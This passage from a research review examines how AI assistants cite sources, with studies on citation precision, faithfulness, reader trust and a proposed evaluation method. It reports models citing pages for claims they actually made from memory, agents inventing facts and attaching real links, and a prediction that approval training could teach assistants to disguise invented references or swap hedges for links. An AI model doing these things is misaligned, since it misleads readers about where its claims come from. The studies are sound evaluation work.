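The pattern in the table may be partly an artefact of how the researchers measured it, because the two judgements behind it overlap. One judge checks whether a retrieved page supports the claim, and the other searches the web to decide whether the claim is true. A true claim that is hard to find online may fail both tests, and its low score would then reflect what is available online more than the model's accuracy.

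The groups probably also contain different kinds of claim. Web pages state prices, dates and names, which a judge can confirm. A model draws on memory for advice, generalisations and connecting remarks that no page contains, such as the claim that a hotel would suit a family. A judge rating the factuality of such a remark may well give it a 3.

Mistakes in matching claims to pages could instead hide part of the difference. If the judge couldn't read a page that supported a claim, the claim would end up in the last column, and enough such claims would raise that column's average. On 30 examples, the judge agreed with the majority of three people 93 percent of the time about whether a source supported a claim, but the people agreed with one another only 78 percent of the time.

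Even if the scores are right, they describe claims after the search, whereas the assistant must decide beforehand whether to look for evidence. Suppose two claims would each have a 40 percent risk of error if the assistant answered from memory. It searches for both and finds a page for only one, which cuts that claim's risk to 4 percent. The finished answer then contains a safe claim with a citation and a risky one without, although the assistant looked for evidence on both.

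In that case the assistant was right to search, and its mistake was to state the second claim as flatly as the first. It could have searched again, hedged or left the claim out. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to score the same claims with search disabled, as Amani and colleagues did for whole answers. Their claim scores don't show whether a model never looked for evidence or looked, found none and asserted the claim anyway.

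## Does a citation show that a claim is supported and where it came from?

A citation can point to a paper that has nothing to do with the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that was asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. It wrote that efficacy against symptomatic Covid-19 had stayed at about 91 percent, and cited a paper by its number in PubMed, the main index of medical research. That number belonged to an eye study that never mentioned a vaccine. The 91 percent was roughly right, and the model had named the correct trial in its text.

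A reader can therefore ask whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim came from it. The eye study exists but doesn't support the claim. A claim's provenance is where it came from, and a page can support a claim that the model wrote from memory.

### Precision, recall and faithfulness

Researchers usually measure support with two percentages. Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that have a supporting citation.

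For example, an assistant makes five claims that need a source. It attaches one link to each of four claims, and three of the linked pages support their claims. Precision is 3/4, or 75 percent, and recall is 3/5, or 60 percent. If the assistant deleted the bad link, precision would rise to 100 percent and recall would stay at 60 percent. So an assistant that cites very selectively can have perfect precision and still leave most of its claims without a source.

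Faithfulness concerns provenance. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- the source is among the documents the model retrieved;
- the source supports the claim;
- the source had a causal effect on the claim.

If the assistant took two of its three supported claims from the linked pages and wrote the third from memory, only two of its four citations are faithful. Precision and recall would be the same wherever the claims came from, because they only compare the finished answer with the pages.

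### Real papers, wrong claims

Early versions of ChatGPT often made up titles, authors and links. Models that can search seem to do this much less. Jeong gave three open models a set of unsolved biomedical research questions and ten tools for searching medical and scientific databases. Of the 4,863 papers and trials they cited, only about 35, or 0.7 percent, didn't exist. GLM-5.1 was the exception, with about 15 percent of its citations invented, mostly registration numbers of clinical trials. (Jeong's first count of invented citations was more than ten times too high, because it treated temporary failures to look up a record as missing records.)

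Support was much worse. GLM-5.1 also served as the judge, comparing the title and abstract of each real source with the claim. The results date from June 2026.

| Model | Real citations judged | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |

The 4.1 percent is only four citations, too few to show much about GLM-5.1 in general. The figures also depend on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 found no support for 10.6 percent of all the citations, while GLM-5.1 found none for 15.9 percent. People without medical training checked a small sample and flagged fewer citations than the models did. Using the full text instead of the abstract made little difference, even though an abstract omits most of a paper. When the judge read the full text for 149 citations,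 it found no support for 16.1 percent. The questions were unusually hard because their answers are unsettled, so models may cite better on ordinary ones.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in leading commercial models that wrote research reports from the web. In results from May 2026, 98.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's links worked and 95.7 percent led to a page on the right topic, but a judge model found the stated facts on the page only 76.8 percent of the time. That was the best result of the 14 models. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but only 47.7 percent of its citations passed the fact check.

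More searching seemed to make citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score on the fact check fell from 79 to 17 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to 58 percent. They think the models were overloaded with information.

Part of the fall may come from how they matched citations to claims. Their program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If the model had written one of those sentences from memory, the program counted it as a claim not supported by the cited page. Longer reports may well contain more such sentences. The fact check therefore counts some missing citations as bad ones, and the models' true precision is probably higher than their scores.

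### Deep research tools

Several companies offer a "deep research" mode, in which an assistant runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Readers are even less likely to check every link in such a report than in a short answer.

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues found that sources fully supported only about half the sentences from the four AI search products they audited. For *DeepTRACE* (2025), Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues put 303 questions to newer products. Of these, 168 were slanted debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. Experts in various fields supplied the rest. The table gives results as of 27 August 2025 for five deep research tools and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

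| Tool | Relevant statements that no listed source supported | Citations that supported their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| You.com Deep Research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The paper's text gives Gemini's last figure as 40.3 percent. The right-hand column is citation precision. The middle column is more lenient than recall, because it counts a statement as supported if any source in the tool's list backs it, even when the link beside the statement leads to a different source.

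The worst results are hard to believe. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or roughly six citations, of which three or four were accurate. The judge considered only about seven of the 30 statements relevant to the question, and if 97.5 percent of those had no support, most reports contained no supported relevant statement. Either nearly all the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements, or the scoring was wrong. The program also couldn't open about 15 percent of the pages, so a statement may count as unsupported because its source was behind a paywall.

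GPT-5 Deep Research's result is easier to accept and shows that a product could already support most of its relevant statements in 2025. The other tools may have improved since then.

### How a made-up claim keeps its links

Deep research tools often divide the work among several agents, which are copies of one or more models with different jobs. One agent searches and summarises, another writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation errors in the reports of three open-source systems back to the agent that made them. One case, from Nvidia's AI-Q, went like this:

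1. A search service summarised some web pages about a new US Space Force office for activity between the Earth and the Moon. The summary included a plan to add the office's tracking data to shared databases, which none of the pages mentioned.
2. A research agent repeated the plan in its notes and attached the web addresses that had come with the summary.
3. The orchestrator summarised the notes accurately and kept the links.

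The finished report linked the invented plan to real articles about the Space Force. Neither the research agent nor the orchestrator misreported what it had received, so a reader could have found the error only by checking the articles, not by comparing the report with the notes.

In another case, a research agent invented a scheduling feature for Google's cloud software, along with commands for using it, and cited the real documentation. The orchestrator left out the commands and described the feature in general terms. This made the false claim harder to detect, because a programmer could no longer try the commands and see them fail.

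Only 0.4 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began in the search summaries, while 14.8 percent began with the research agents and 84.7 percent with the orchestrator. Most of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, such as dropping a link that was in the notes. But about 31 percent of all the errors in the final reports were claims that the agent's own material didn't support.

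Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall on 20 questions in August 2026. Recall was 58.7 percent for AI-Q, whose orchestrator was GPT-5.2, and 28.5 percent for MS-Agent, which used GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it. Some of MS-Agent's errors were clerical, because its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open. TrajectoryKit, which ran entirely on the small model gpt-oss-20b, had a recall of 7.1 percent. It repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them.

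The researchers tried two simple fixes on AI-Q, using 50 questions. One told the orchestrator, in an extra sentence in its instructions, not to use information without a citation. The other gave the orchestrator raw extracts from the web pages instead of the research agents' notes. Each raised recall from about 65 to 70 percent, but that gain is uncertain because the standard errors were 3 to 4 points. Precision rose from 88 to 91 percent with the extra instruction and to 94 percent with the extracts.

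### Citations chosen to fit the answer

Even if the cited page supports the claim, the model may have had the answer before it looked at the page. Wallat and colleagues call a citation post-rationalised when a model answers from memory and then finds a document to match.

They give the example of a model that has learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany and retrieves two documents, one stating this and one praising Berlin's nightlife. If the model cites the first because it matches what the model had already learned, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites the second because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is also wrong. A reader who opens the cited page can spot the wrong citation, but can't tell whether a correct one is faithful or post-rationalised.

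Wallat and colleagues therefore tested whether they could get a model to cite an irrelevant document. They used Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to a document that didn't support the claim, and asked the question again. In one case they added "Carl Weathers" to an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited that article, along with two proper sources, for the fact that Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films.

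The model cited the altered document 12 percent of the time when the document came from an unrelated question, and 57 percent of the time when it was relevant to the question but the model hadn't cited it before. The 57 percent figure measures how often the model cited a planted phrase under the conditions most likely to produce that error. Ordinary documents don't contain planted phrases, so the paper overstates its result when it concludes that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness.

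Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and checked how often it would have cited each document without the planted words. In their main version, the planted words caused the model to switch its citation for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. They also tested three search models, including Search-R1, that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding right answers. They found no sign that this training made the citations more faithful, though they could have missed a change of less than about 7 percentage points. The result is unsurprising, since the reward didn't depend on the citations.

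These tests show that models choose citations partly by matching words, but not that the answers came from memory. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model first cited Heath Ledger's biography for the fact that he played the Joker. After the researchers added four words of the model's answer to a summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited that summary instead. The model could have read about Ledger's role in the biography both times and cited the wrong document the second time.

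### Changing the page and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether an answer came from memory. They used questions whose answers usually contain a date or another number, and worked like this:

1. Give the model a question and five retrieved passages, and have it answer with citations.
2. Find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
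3. Replace that value with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
4. Ask the question again with the altered passages.
5. If the model gives the false value, count the claim as coming from the passages. If it gives the original value, count the claim as coming from memory. If it gives neither, discard the case.

Qwen2.5-7B, for example, wrote that Apple released the first iPhone on 29 June 1967, because the altered passages gave that year. The answer is wrong, but it shows that the model was using its sources. When asked about the Seljuk Empire, the same model correctly wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two passages. The altered passages said 1866, so the correct date must have come from memory.

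The table gives the results, published in November 2026.

| Model | Claims from memory | Of those, share with a citation | Claims from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four models with more than 1.5 billion weights cited sources for 89 to 100 percent of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing about where a claim came from by seeing that it had a citation.

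The share of claims from memory depends on how far the researchers moved the date. The table is based on moves of 18 to 40 years. With moves of 2 to 5 years, the share fell to 4.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. With moves of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3 and 17.6 percent. It is reasonable for a model to reject a passage that puts the iPhone in the nineteenth century, and Abbas and colleagues accept that they partly measured resistance to contradicting evidence. In an earlier version of the test, they had forgotten to change the titles of the passages, which inflated the rates because models could still read the true date there. Correcting this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate on the main set of questions from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

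All six models were small and open, with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights, so the rates may not apply to the leading assistants. Among the Qwen models, the share of claims from memory mostly rose with size. But in about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the date from the passages and warned that the date looked wrong, which the smaller ones hardly ever did. The researchers counted these answers as claims from the passages. A reader would probably want this kind of answer, and a stronger assistant might give it more often.

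### Why support checkers miss it

Developers often check citations with a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Abbas and colleagues tested whether such a checker scored claims from memory lower than claims from the passages. Given one of each, it scored the claim from memory lower between 45 and 55 percent of the time, depending on which model had written the claims. That is about as often as it would by chance. Three other checkers did no better overall.

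The checkers missed the difference between the dates in the claims and those in the cited passages, which a better checker, or a person who opened the page, could have caught. The researchers had removed the original value from every passage, so a claim from memory contradicted the passage it cited. In all 35 cases for Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage lacked the stated value. The researchers explain the result by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written, so a check for agreement can't catch it. That is true in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the claims and passages disagreed.

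When the page and the model's memory agree, as they usually do, even a perfect check that the page supports the claim can't show whether the model used the page. Requiring a word-for-word quotation doesn't solve this, since a model can find a matching quotation after deciding on its answer.

### Citing during writing or afterwards

Some systems write citations along with the answer, while others finish a draft and then search for a source for each claim. Wallat and colleagues consider citations added afterwards unfaithful by design, because a page found after a sentence was written can't have influenced it. A system that corrects its draft when the page disagrees would be an exception, since the page would then affect the claim.

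But adding citations afterwards may give readers more sources. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches, mostly with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. They scored citations against a list of correct ones instead of checking whether each source supported its claim. On general questions, the most elaborate method of citing afterwards included 75 percent of the listed sources, while its counterpart that cited during writing included 37 percent. On a set of claims to verify, citing afterwards again included more of the listed sources (74 against 27 percent), but citing during writing scored higher for correctness (94 against 75 percent).

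Those last two results need some caution because they don't fit together. Saxena and colleagues define correctness as a combined score for precision and recall against the list. A method that finds only 27 percent of the listed sources can't score above about 43 percent, so they must have calculated one of the figures differently. The general trade-off is still plausible, because a system that writes first can search separately for each claim, while one that cites as it writes can use only the pages it already has.

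### Does provenance matter if the source supports the claim?

A citation can arguably support a claim even if the assistant didn't get the claim from the cited source. If a teacher opens a page from Paraguay's statistics office and finds the population figure the assistant gave her, she has good evidence for it, however the assistant arrived at it. People also write things they already know and then look up references for them. If the page agrees with what the assistant remembered, the claim may even be more likely to be true than if it rested on the page alone, provided the assistant didn't learn the figure from that page or from copies of it.

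It can also be unclear what provenance means when both the model's memory and the page contain the answer. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of the claims in the test. When the researchers changed the value in the passages, it gave the new value for 191 of those claims. With the original passages, either its memory or the page would have been enough to produce the claim, so there may be no single right answer about which one did.

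The argument on the other side is strongest when sources disagree. Suppose a model has learned the wrong founding year for a town, 10 percent of web pages about the town repeat the same mistake, and a search returns five pages. If the pages are independent, the chance that at least one gives the wrong year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. In those cases, a model that looks only for agreement will find a page that supports its mistake and cite it. Taking the year from one page at random would produce the wrong year only 10 percent of the time. The reader will see a working link to a page that backs the claim, but not any pages that contradict it.

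A post-rationalised citation therefore gives the reader something to check, but no independent reason to think that the model used the evidence to reach its answer. That matters most to people who don't open the link and take it as a sign that the assistant looked up the answer. It also matters when facts change. If a new census revises Paraguay's population, a model that answers from memory may give the old figure and link to the new one, much as Qwen2.5-7B answered 1037 and cited passages that gave 1866. The citation then also fails to support the claim, but only readers who open the page will find out.

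Wallat and colleagues propose that a claim from memory should have no citation, or should name "model memory" as its source. Leaving out the citation seems a poor choice, because it avoids misstating where the claim came from but takes away the reader's means of checking it. It would be better to keep the link and tell the reader that the model answered from memory and found a page that agrees.

For that, the assistant would have to know which of its claims came from memory. Abbas and colleagues built a detector that compares the model's probabilities with and without the passages, but at best only 45 percent of the claims it flagged had come from memory. A developer can more easily record which pages the assistant had opened before it wrote each sentence. A claim can't have come from a cited page that the assistant hadn't yet opened, but a record that it had opened the page doesn't establish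 that it used it.

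## How citations change what readers believe

The case for sourcing everything depends on readers sometimes opening the sources. The courts' approach depends on readers objecting when something seems wrong, and default trust depends on them noticing reasons for doubt. If most readers take a link as a sign of quality, a citation could make a false claim more convincing.

### Random sources

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from GPT-4 and were at most three sentences long. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five. Just over half of those who saw citations were shown the top Google results for the answer. The rest saw links taken at random from other participants' questions,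 so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about cooking.

Answers without citations scored 7.73 on average, those with one citation 8.10, and those with five 8.17. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five could easily be chance.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. After they adjusted for factors such as age and education, real citations added 0.394 points to trust, and random ones added 0.268 less, or 0.126. An effect that small could be due to chance, especially since the analysis treats ten ratings by one person as if ten people had given them.

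The researchers counted a citation as checked when a participant moved the mouse over its number, which displayed the link's address, whether or not the participant read the page. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8 percent. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, probably partly because they checked the ones they already doubted. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as an answer with no citation (7.55 against 7.73). Oddly, they didn't trust the chatbot's later answers any less, although it had just cited an irrelevant page.

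### Links to nothing

A much larger experiment gives better evidence that bad references can raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results. The nine questions covered topics including gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. People trusted the answers more, and were more willing to share them, when they came with reference links. The effect was the same whether the references were valid, broken or invented. People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the answers, but this evidently didn't help them tell good references from bad.

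The effect was clear for only three of the nine questions, those about inflation, police oversight and whether AI will replace jobs. It wasn't clear for healthcare or vaccines, so we can't assume a link would make the teacher trust the paracetamol limit more.

Li and Aral also tried colouring the text to show how confident the model was. Trust fell when they marked only low-confidence passages in orange, and fell less when they also marked high-confidence passages in green. This complicates the view that evidence should match risk. Readers should trust a doubtful sentence less, but if a company honestly marks its doubtful sentences, people may trust the whole answer less.

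Citations that lead straight to the evidence can make readers more discerning. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two experiments, with 90 participants each, on a chatbot that makes claims about a set of data and cites the analysis behind each one. When all the claims were correct, people tended to rate them as more accurate with citations than without any explanation. When some were wrong, people appeared to rate the wrong ones as less accurate if those claims had citations. But the participants' task was to assess the claims, so they had more reason to look at the evidence than most users do.

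### How often people open sources

The Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 1 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a source it cited. People clicked on ordinary search results in 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. The researchers collected the overviews in April and counted only the first three sources in each, so they probably missed some clicks.

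Chatbot users seem to check references somewhat more. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which people hovered over about 22 percent of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12 percent, the highest rates of any chatbot tested. Participants were highly satisfied even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

A link can be worth adding even if few readers open it. Under the decision rule, it is worth adding when the risk of error exceeds *k*/(*qL*). Suppose the assistant has already searched, so the burden of adding a link (*k*) is only 0.05 units, and an error would do 100 units of harm (*L*). If 12 percent of readers open the link and all of them spot the error (*q* = 0.12), the threshold is 0.05/(0.12 × 100), or about 0.4 percent. If 1 percent of readers open it, the threshold is 5 percent.

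But the rule assumes that a link never does harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that readers would believe a false claim 80 percent of the time if it had no link, and 88 percent of the time if it had a link they didn't open. If 5 percent of readers open the link and reject the claim, 0.95 × 88, or 83.6 percent, still believe it, which is more than if the assistant had given no source. The link reduces false belief only if more than about 9 percent of readers open it. ChatGPT's users would just pass that mark, while readers of AI Overviews would fall far short. (When the claim is true, of course, the extra trust is a benefit.)

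The average also doesn't show which claims people check. Ding and colleagues think people mostly check claims they already doubt. If so, few will open the link beside a plausible but wrong founding year.

### Votes for more citations

On the website Search Arena, users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models that can search the web, and vote for the one they prefer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 of these votes and found that answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, they also had a model check whether each cited page supported its claim, and estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning, with 0 meaning no effect. Supporting citations scored 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. At either value, a one-unit increase in their citation measure would turn an even contest into roughly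 57 to 43. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

These are correlations, and users also preferred longer answers, which tend to contain more citations of every kind. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were near misses, where the answer went slightly beyond the page's content. Still, users showed hardly any sign of telling useful citations from useless ones.

Researchers who vote on answers to scientific questions are more demanding. *SciArena* (2025), a study of a similar site for researchers, found that supporting citations helped an answer (0.155) and irrelevant ones hurt it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these votes, controlling for the length and content of the answers. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points,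 while the same increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller set of 169 votes by annotators with PhD-level training, a one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches between the in-text citations and the reference list lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 10 points.

The annotators in both sets could open the sources, but the votes don't record how often they did. Someone who knows a field can often see that a reference is out of place without reading it, but the teacher doesn't have that advantage with a page about Paraguayan local politics.

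### Models that read citations

Assistants also read other people's citations, in web pages and in users' questions. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim came with a real citation, an invented citation or no citation. Averaged over true and false claims, real and invented citations both raised every model's error rate.

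The worst combination was a true claim with an invented citation. Models' error rates on true claims were higher with an invented citation than with none, by between 3.23 percentage points (DeepSeek V3.2) and 22.29 points (Llama 3.1 8B). GPT 5.4 mini's error rate rose from 17.6 to 37.3 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 32.1 to 47.1 percent. The prestige of the invented journal made no consistent difference.

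Llama, Claude and GPT seem to have treated an invented citation as a reason to reject the claim, although Khurana and colleagues describe the effect as pressure from authority. These three models made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones (by 6.5 to 13.9 points), whereas a model that deferred to citations would accept true claims more readily. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 made more errors on both, which fits neither explanation well.

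Some of the suspicion may have been reasonable. Error rates were highest for general knowledge, at up to 78 percent, and half of all the invented citations came from a field other than the claim's. Even the "real" citations for general knowledge came from science, law and medicine. It is reasonable for a model to question a medical journal cited in support of a fact about a film, and the judge model may have counted some of these objections as denials of the fact.

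### Models that grade answers

Developers increasingly use models as judges to decide which of two answers is better. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether an invented book reference, web address or quotation could sway these judges. The researchers added one to the worse answer in each pair, then to the better answer instead. The table shows, for five of the seven judges, how often they chose the better answer.

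| Judge | No citation added | Invented citation on the worse answer | Invented citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, favoured whichever answer had the citation. All the others favoured the answer without it, and the 2026 models did so strongly enough to reject most of the better answers when those had the citation. They chose the better answer more often when the worse one had the citation, but only because they were judging the citation and not the answer.

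This may not be a fault. Some of the citations were absurd, including one that has Nelson Mandela comment on a bird leaving its nest. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test real citations, so it isn't clear whether the judges dislike fake citations or dislike citations added to an answer afterward.

Hou and colleagues found that model judges also react to how a reference looks. They altered the reference lists in answers and gave the answers to four judges that couldn't open the sources. Scrambling the titles or putting in wrong years lowered the judges' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title had another paper's link, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, even though this is the change that would send a reader to the wrong page.

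### What an assistant learns from approval

Developers train assistants partly on comparisons like these, which makes the assistants more likely to give the kind of answer that people or model judges prefer. A model trained on Search Arena's votes would gain almost as much by citing any page that looks related as by citing one that supports its claim.

The assistant would also learn to put citations where people like them. Ando and Harada's readers especially wanted them on medical claims, so the paracetamol limit would get a link whether or not the assistant was likely to be wrong about it. Li and Aral's results suggest that readers trust an answer less when it expresses uncertainty and more when it has a link. If so, the assistant would gain approval by replacing "I think" with a citation, which would be worst for the claims it is least sure of.

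None of these studies trained an assistant on such votes, so this is a prediction, and it depends on who judges. Votes by SciArena's researchers would discourage irrelevant citations. Hou and colleagues suggest giving human judges clear rules for assessing citations and tools that show them the key passages. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues similarly gave WebGPT's raters extracts from its sources.

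If the 2026 model judges penalize citations that look invented, an assistant could learn to cite real pages, to stop citing, or to make invented references look more ordinary. It would have a much stronger reason to cite real pages if the judges opened each one and compared it with the claim.

### Checking on behalf of others

Defenders of citations can reply that a source may protect readers even if nobody in the conversation opens it. Without sources to check, Jeong and Onweller and colleagues could not have measured how often the models' citations fail. A developer who learns from such an audit that a quarter of a product's citations don't support their claims can improve it for everyone, including people who never open a source.

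Relying on readers to check citations works best for text that many people see, such as a Wikipedia article, where one reader who opens a source can get the page corrected for later readers. If a teacher doesn't check the answer an assistant gives her, nobody else will, unless the developer samples conversations or runs an automatic check.

Even people whose job includes checking references often don't do it thoroughly. In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers of academic papers admitted this, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference. That sample is tiny. More worryingly, 44 percent of respondents said they would check a suspicious reference privately or ignore it, neither of which helps the next reader.

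A program could check every link before the reader sees the answer, and the assistant could remove a claim that failed or search again. The program would have to be better than the small checkers that Abbas and colleagues tested, which missed wrong dates. If such checks were reliable, a reader who takes a link as a sign of quality would usually be right.

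## How to test whether an assistant draws the line well

A program that opened every link could detect citations that don't support their claims, but it couldn't determine whether the assistant had provided sources for the right claims. Suppose two assistants give the teacher the same six claims about Paraguay, and each includes two accurate links. One links the capital and the multiplication, and the other links the population and the story about the mayor. Both have a citation precision of 100 percent, and they have the same recall if every claim counts as needing a source. Accuracy tests don't measure the difference either, because they only score whether the answers are right.

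For the citation score in *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), annotators first sorted statements by where they came from. About 87 percent came from the passages the model had received, 9 percent followed from earlier parts of the answer, 3 percent came from the model's memory and the rest repeated the question. The annotators then rated citations only for statements from the passages. This is fairer to a model that can't search for more passages, but it leaves out the claims from memory, which are the ones most important to examine when testing whether an assistant knows when to back a claim with evidence.

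Zhang and colleagues' clinical test has the opposite fault. An assistant scores highest by giving a quotation for every claim, so one that left out only the unnecessary quotations would lose marks.

### Building the test

A better test would compare how likely the model was to get each claim wrong from memory with whether the assistant backed it. A tester could build it like this:

1. Collect messages that people have really sent, and let the assistant answer them with its usual tools and instructions.
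2. Split each answer into claims, leaving out sentences that only repeat the question.
3. Turn each claim into a question that doesn't give away the answer, such as "When was Eliot, Maine, founded?"
4. Switch search off and ask the same model each question ten times, in separate conversations, telling it to make its best guess.
5. Grade the guesses against a source the assistant didn't use. The share of wrong guesses estimates the error risk.
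6. Have several people label how doubtful each claim seems, and several others label how much harm it would do if it were false. Neither group should see the citations or the error rates.
7. Record which claims the assistant searched for, and which it cited, in its original answers.
8. Compare those choices with the error risk and the labels.

Telling the model to guess matters because a tester has no answer to grade when the model replies "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave GPT-5 mini 4,326 short factual questions. The model declined to answer 63.2 percent of them, but only 1.5 percent when they told it to guess.

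Multiple-choice questions make models look better informed than they are. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that models with search disabled still answered 51 to 61 percent of five-option news questions correctly. If a model that scores 57 percent guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, it knows only (0.57 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 46 percent, of the answers. A question's wording can also hint at the answer. Pathirage and Srijomkwan asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi, and a model that had never seen the report could sensibly guess gold.

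The test needs several annotators because people differ in what they doubt. The share who doubt a claim estimates its disputability, so if three out of ten doubt it, its disputability is about 0.3. When annotators rate harm, they should include harm to people outside the conversation, such as the previous mayor.

The tester should identify the assistant's searches from its log rather than its links, since Abbas and colleagues found that models often cite sources for claims they made from memory. The version of the assistant tested also matters. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared a chat product with the same company's interface for programmers and found that, for the same prompts, only 4 percent of the cited web addresses appeared in both. A test run through the programmers' interface may therefore reveal little about the product the teacher uses.

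### A worked example

Here is an invented result for 100 claims. For simplicity, a claim counts as wrong from memory if most of its ten guesses were wrong.

| | Wrong from memory | Right from memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backed | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Bare | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The assistant backed 14 of the 20 claims it would have got wrong from memory, or 70 percent. If it had picked 50 claims to back at random, it would have backed about half of those 20. It would have got 28 percent of the backed claims wrong from memory, compared with 12 percent of the unbacked ones. So the assistant tended to back the riskier claims, though it still left six of the 20 without evidence.

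A single score should also count restraint, the share of safe claims left uncited. Otherwise, citing everything would earn the top score. The assistant left 44 of the 80 safe claims uncited, or 55 percent. Averaging this with its 70 percent coverage gives a balanced score of (0.70 + 0.55)/2 = 0.625. An assistant that chooses which claims to cite at random scores 0.5 on average, however many it cites, because each point it gains in coverage lowers its restraint by a point.

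A test of 100 claims is small. An assistant that picked 50 of them at random would cover at least 14 of the 20 errors about 4 percent of the time.

### Equal volume and unequal stakes

Call that assistant A, and suppose assistant B would get the same 20 of the 100 claims wrong from memory. B backs 90 of the claims, including 19 of the 20 errors. It backs more of the errors than A does, but mainly because it cites evidence for nearly everything. It leaves only 9 of the 80 safe claims without evidence, so its balanced score is about 0.53.

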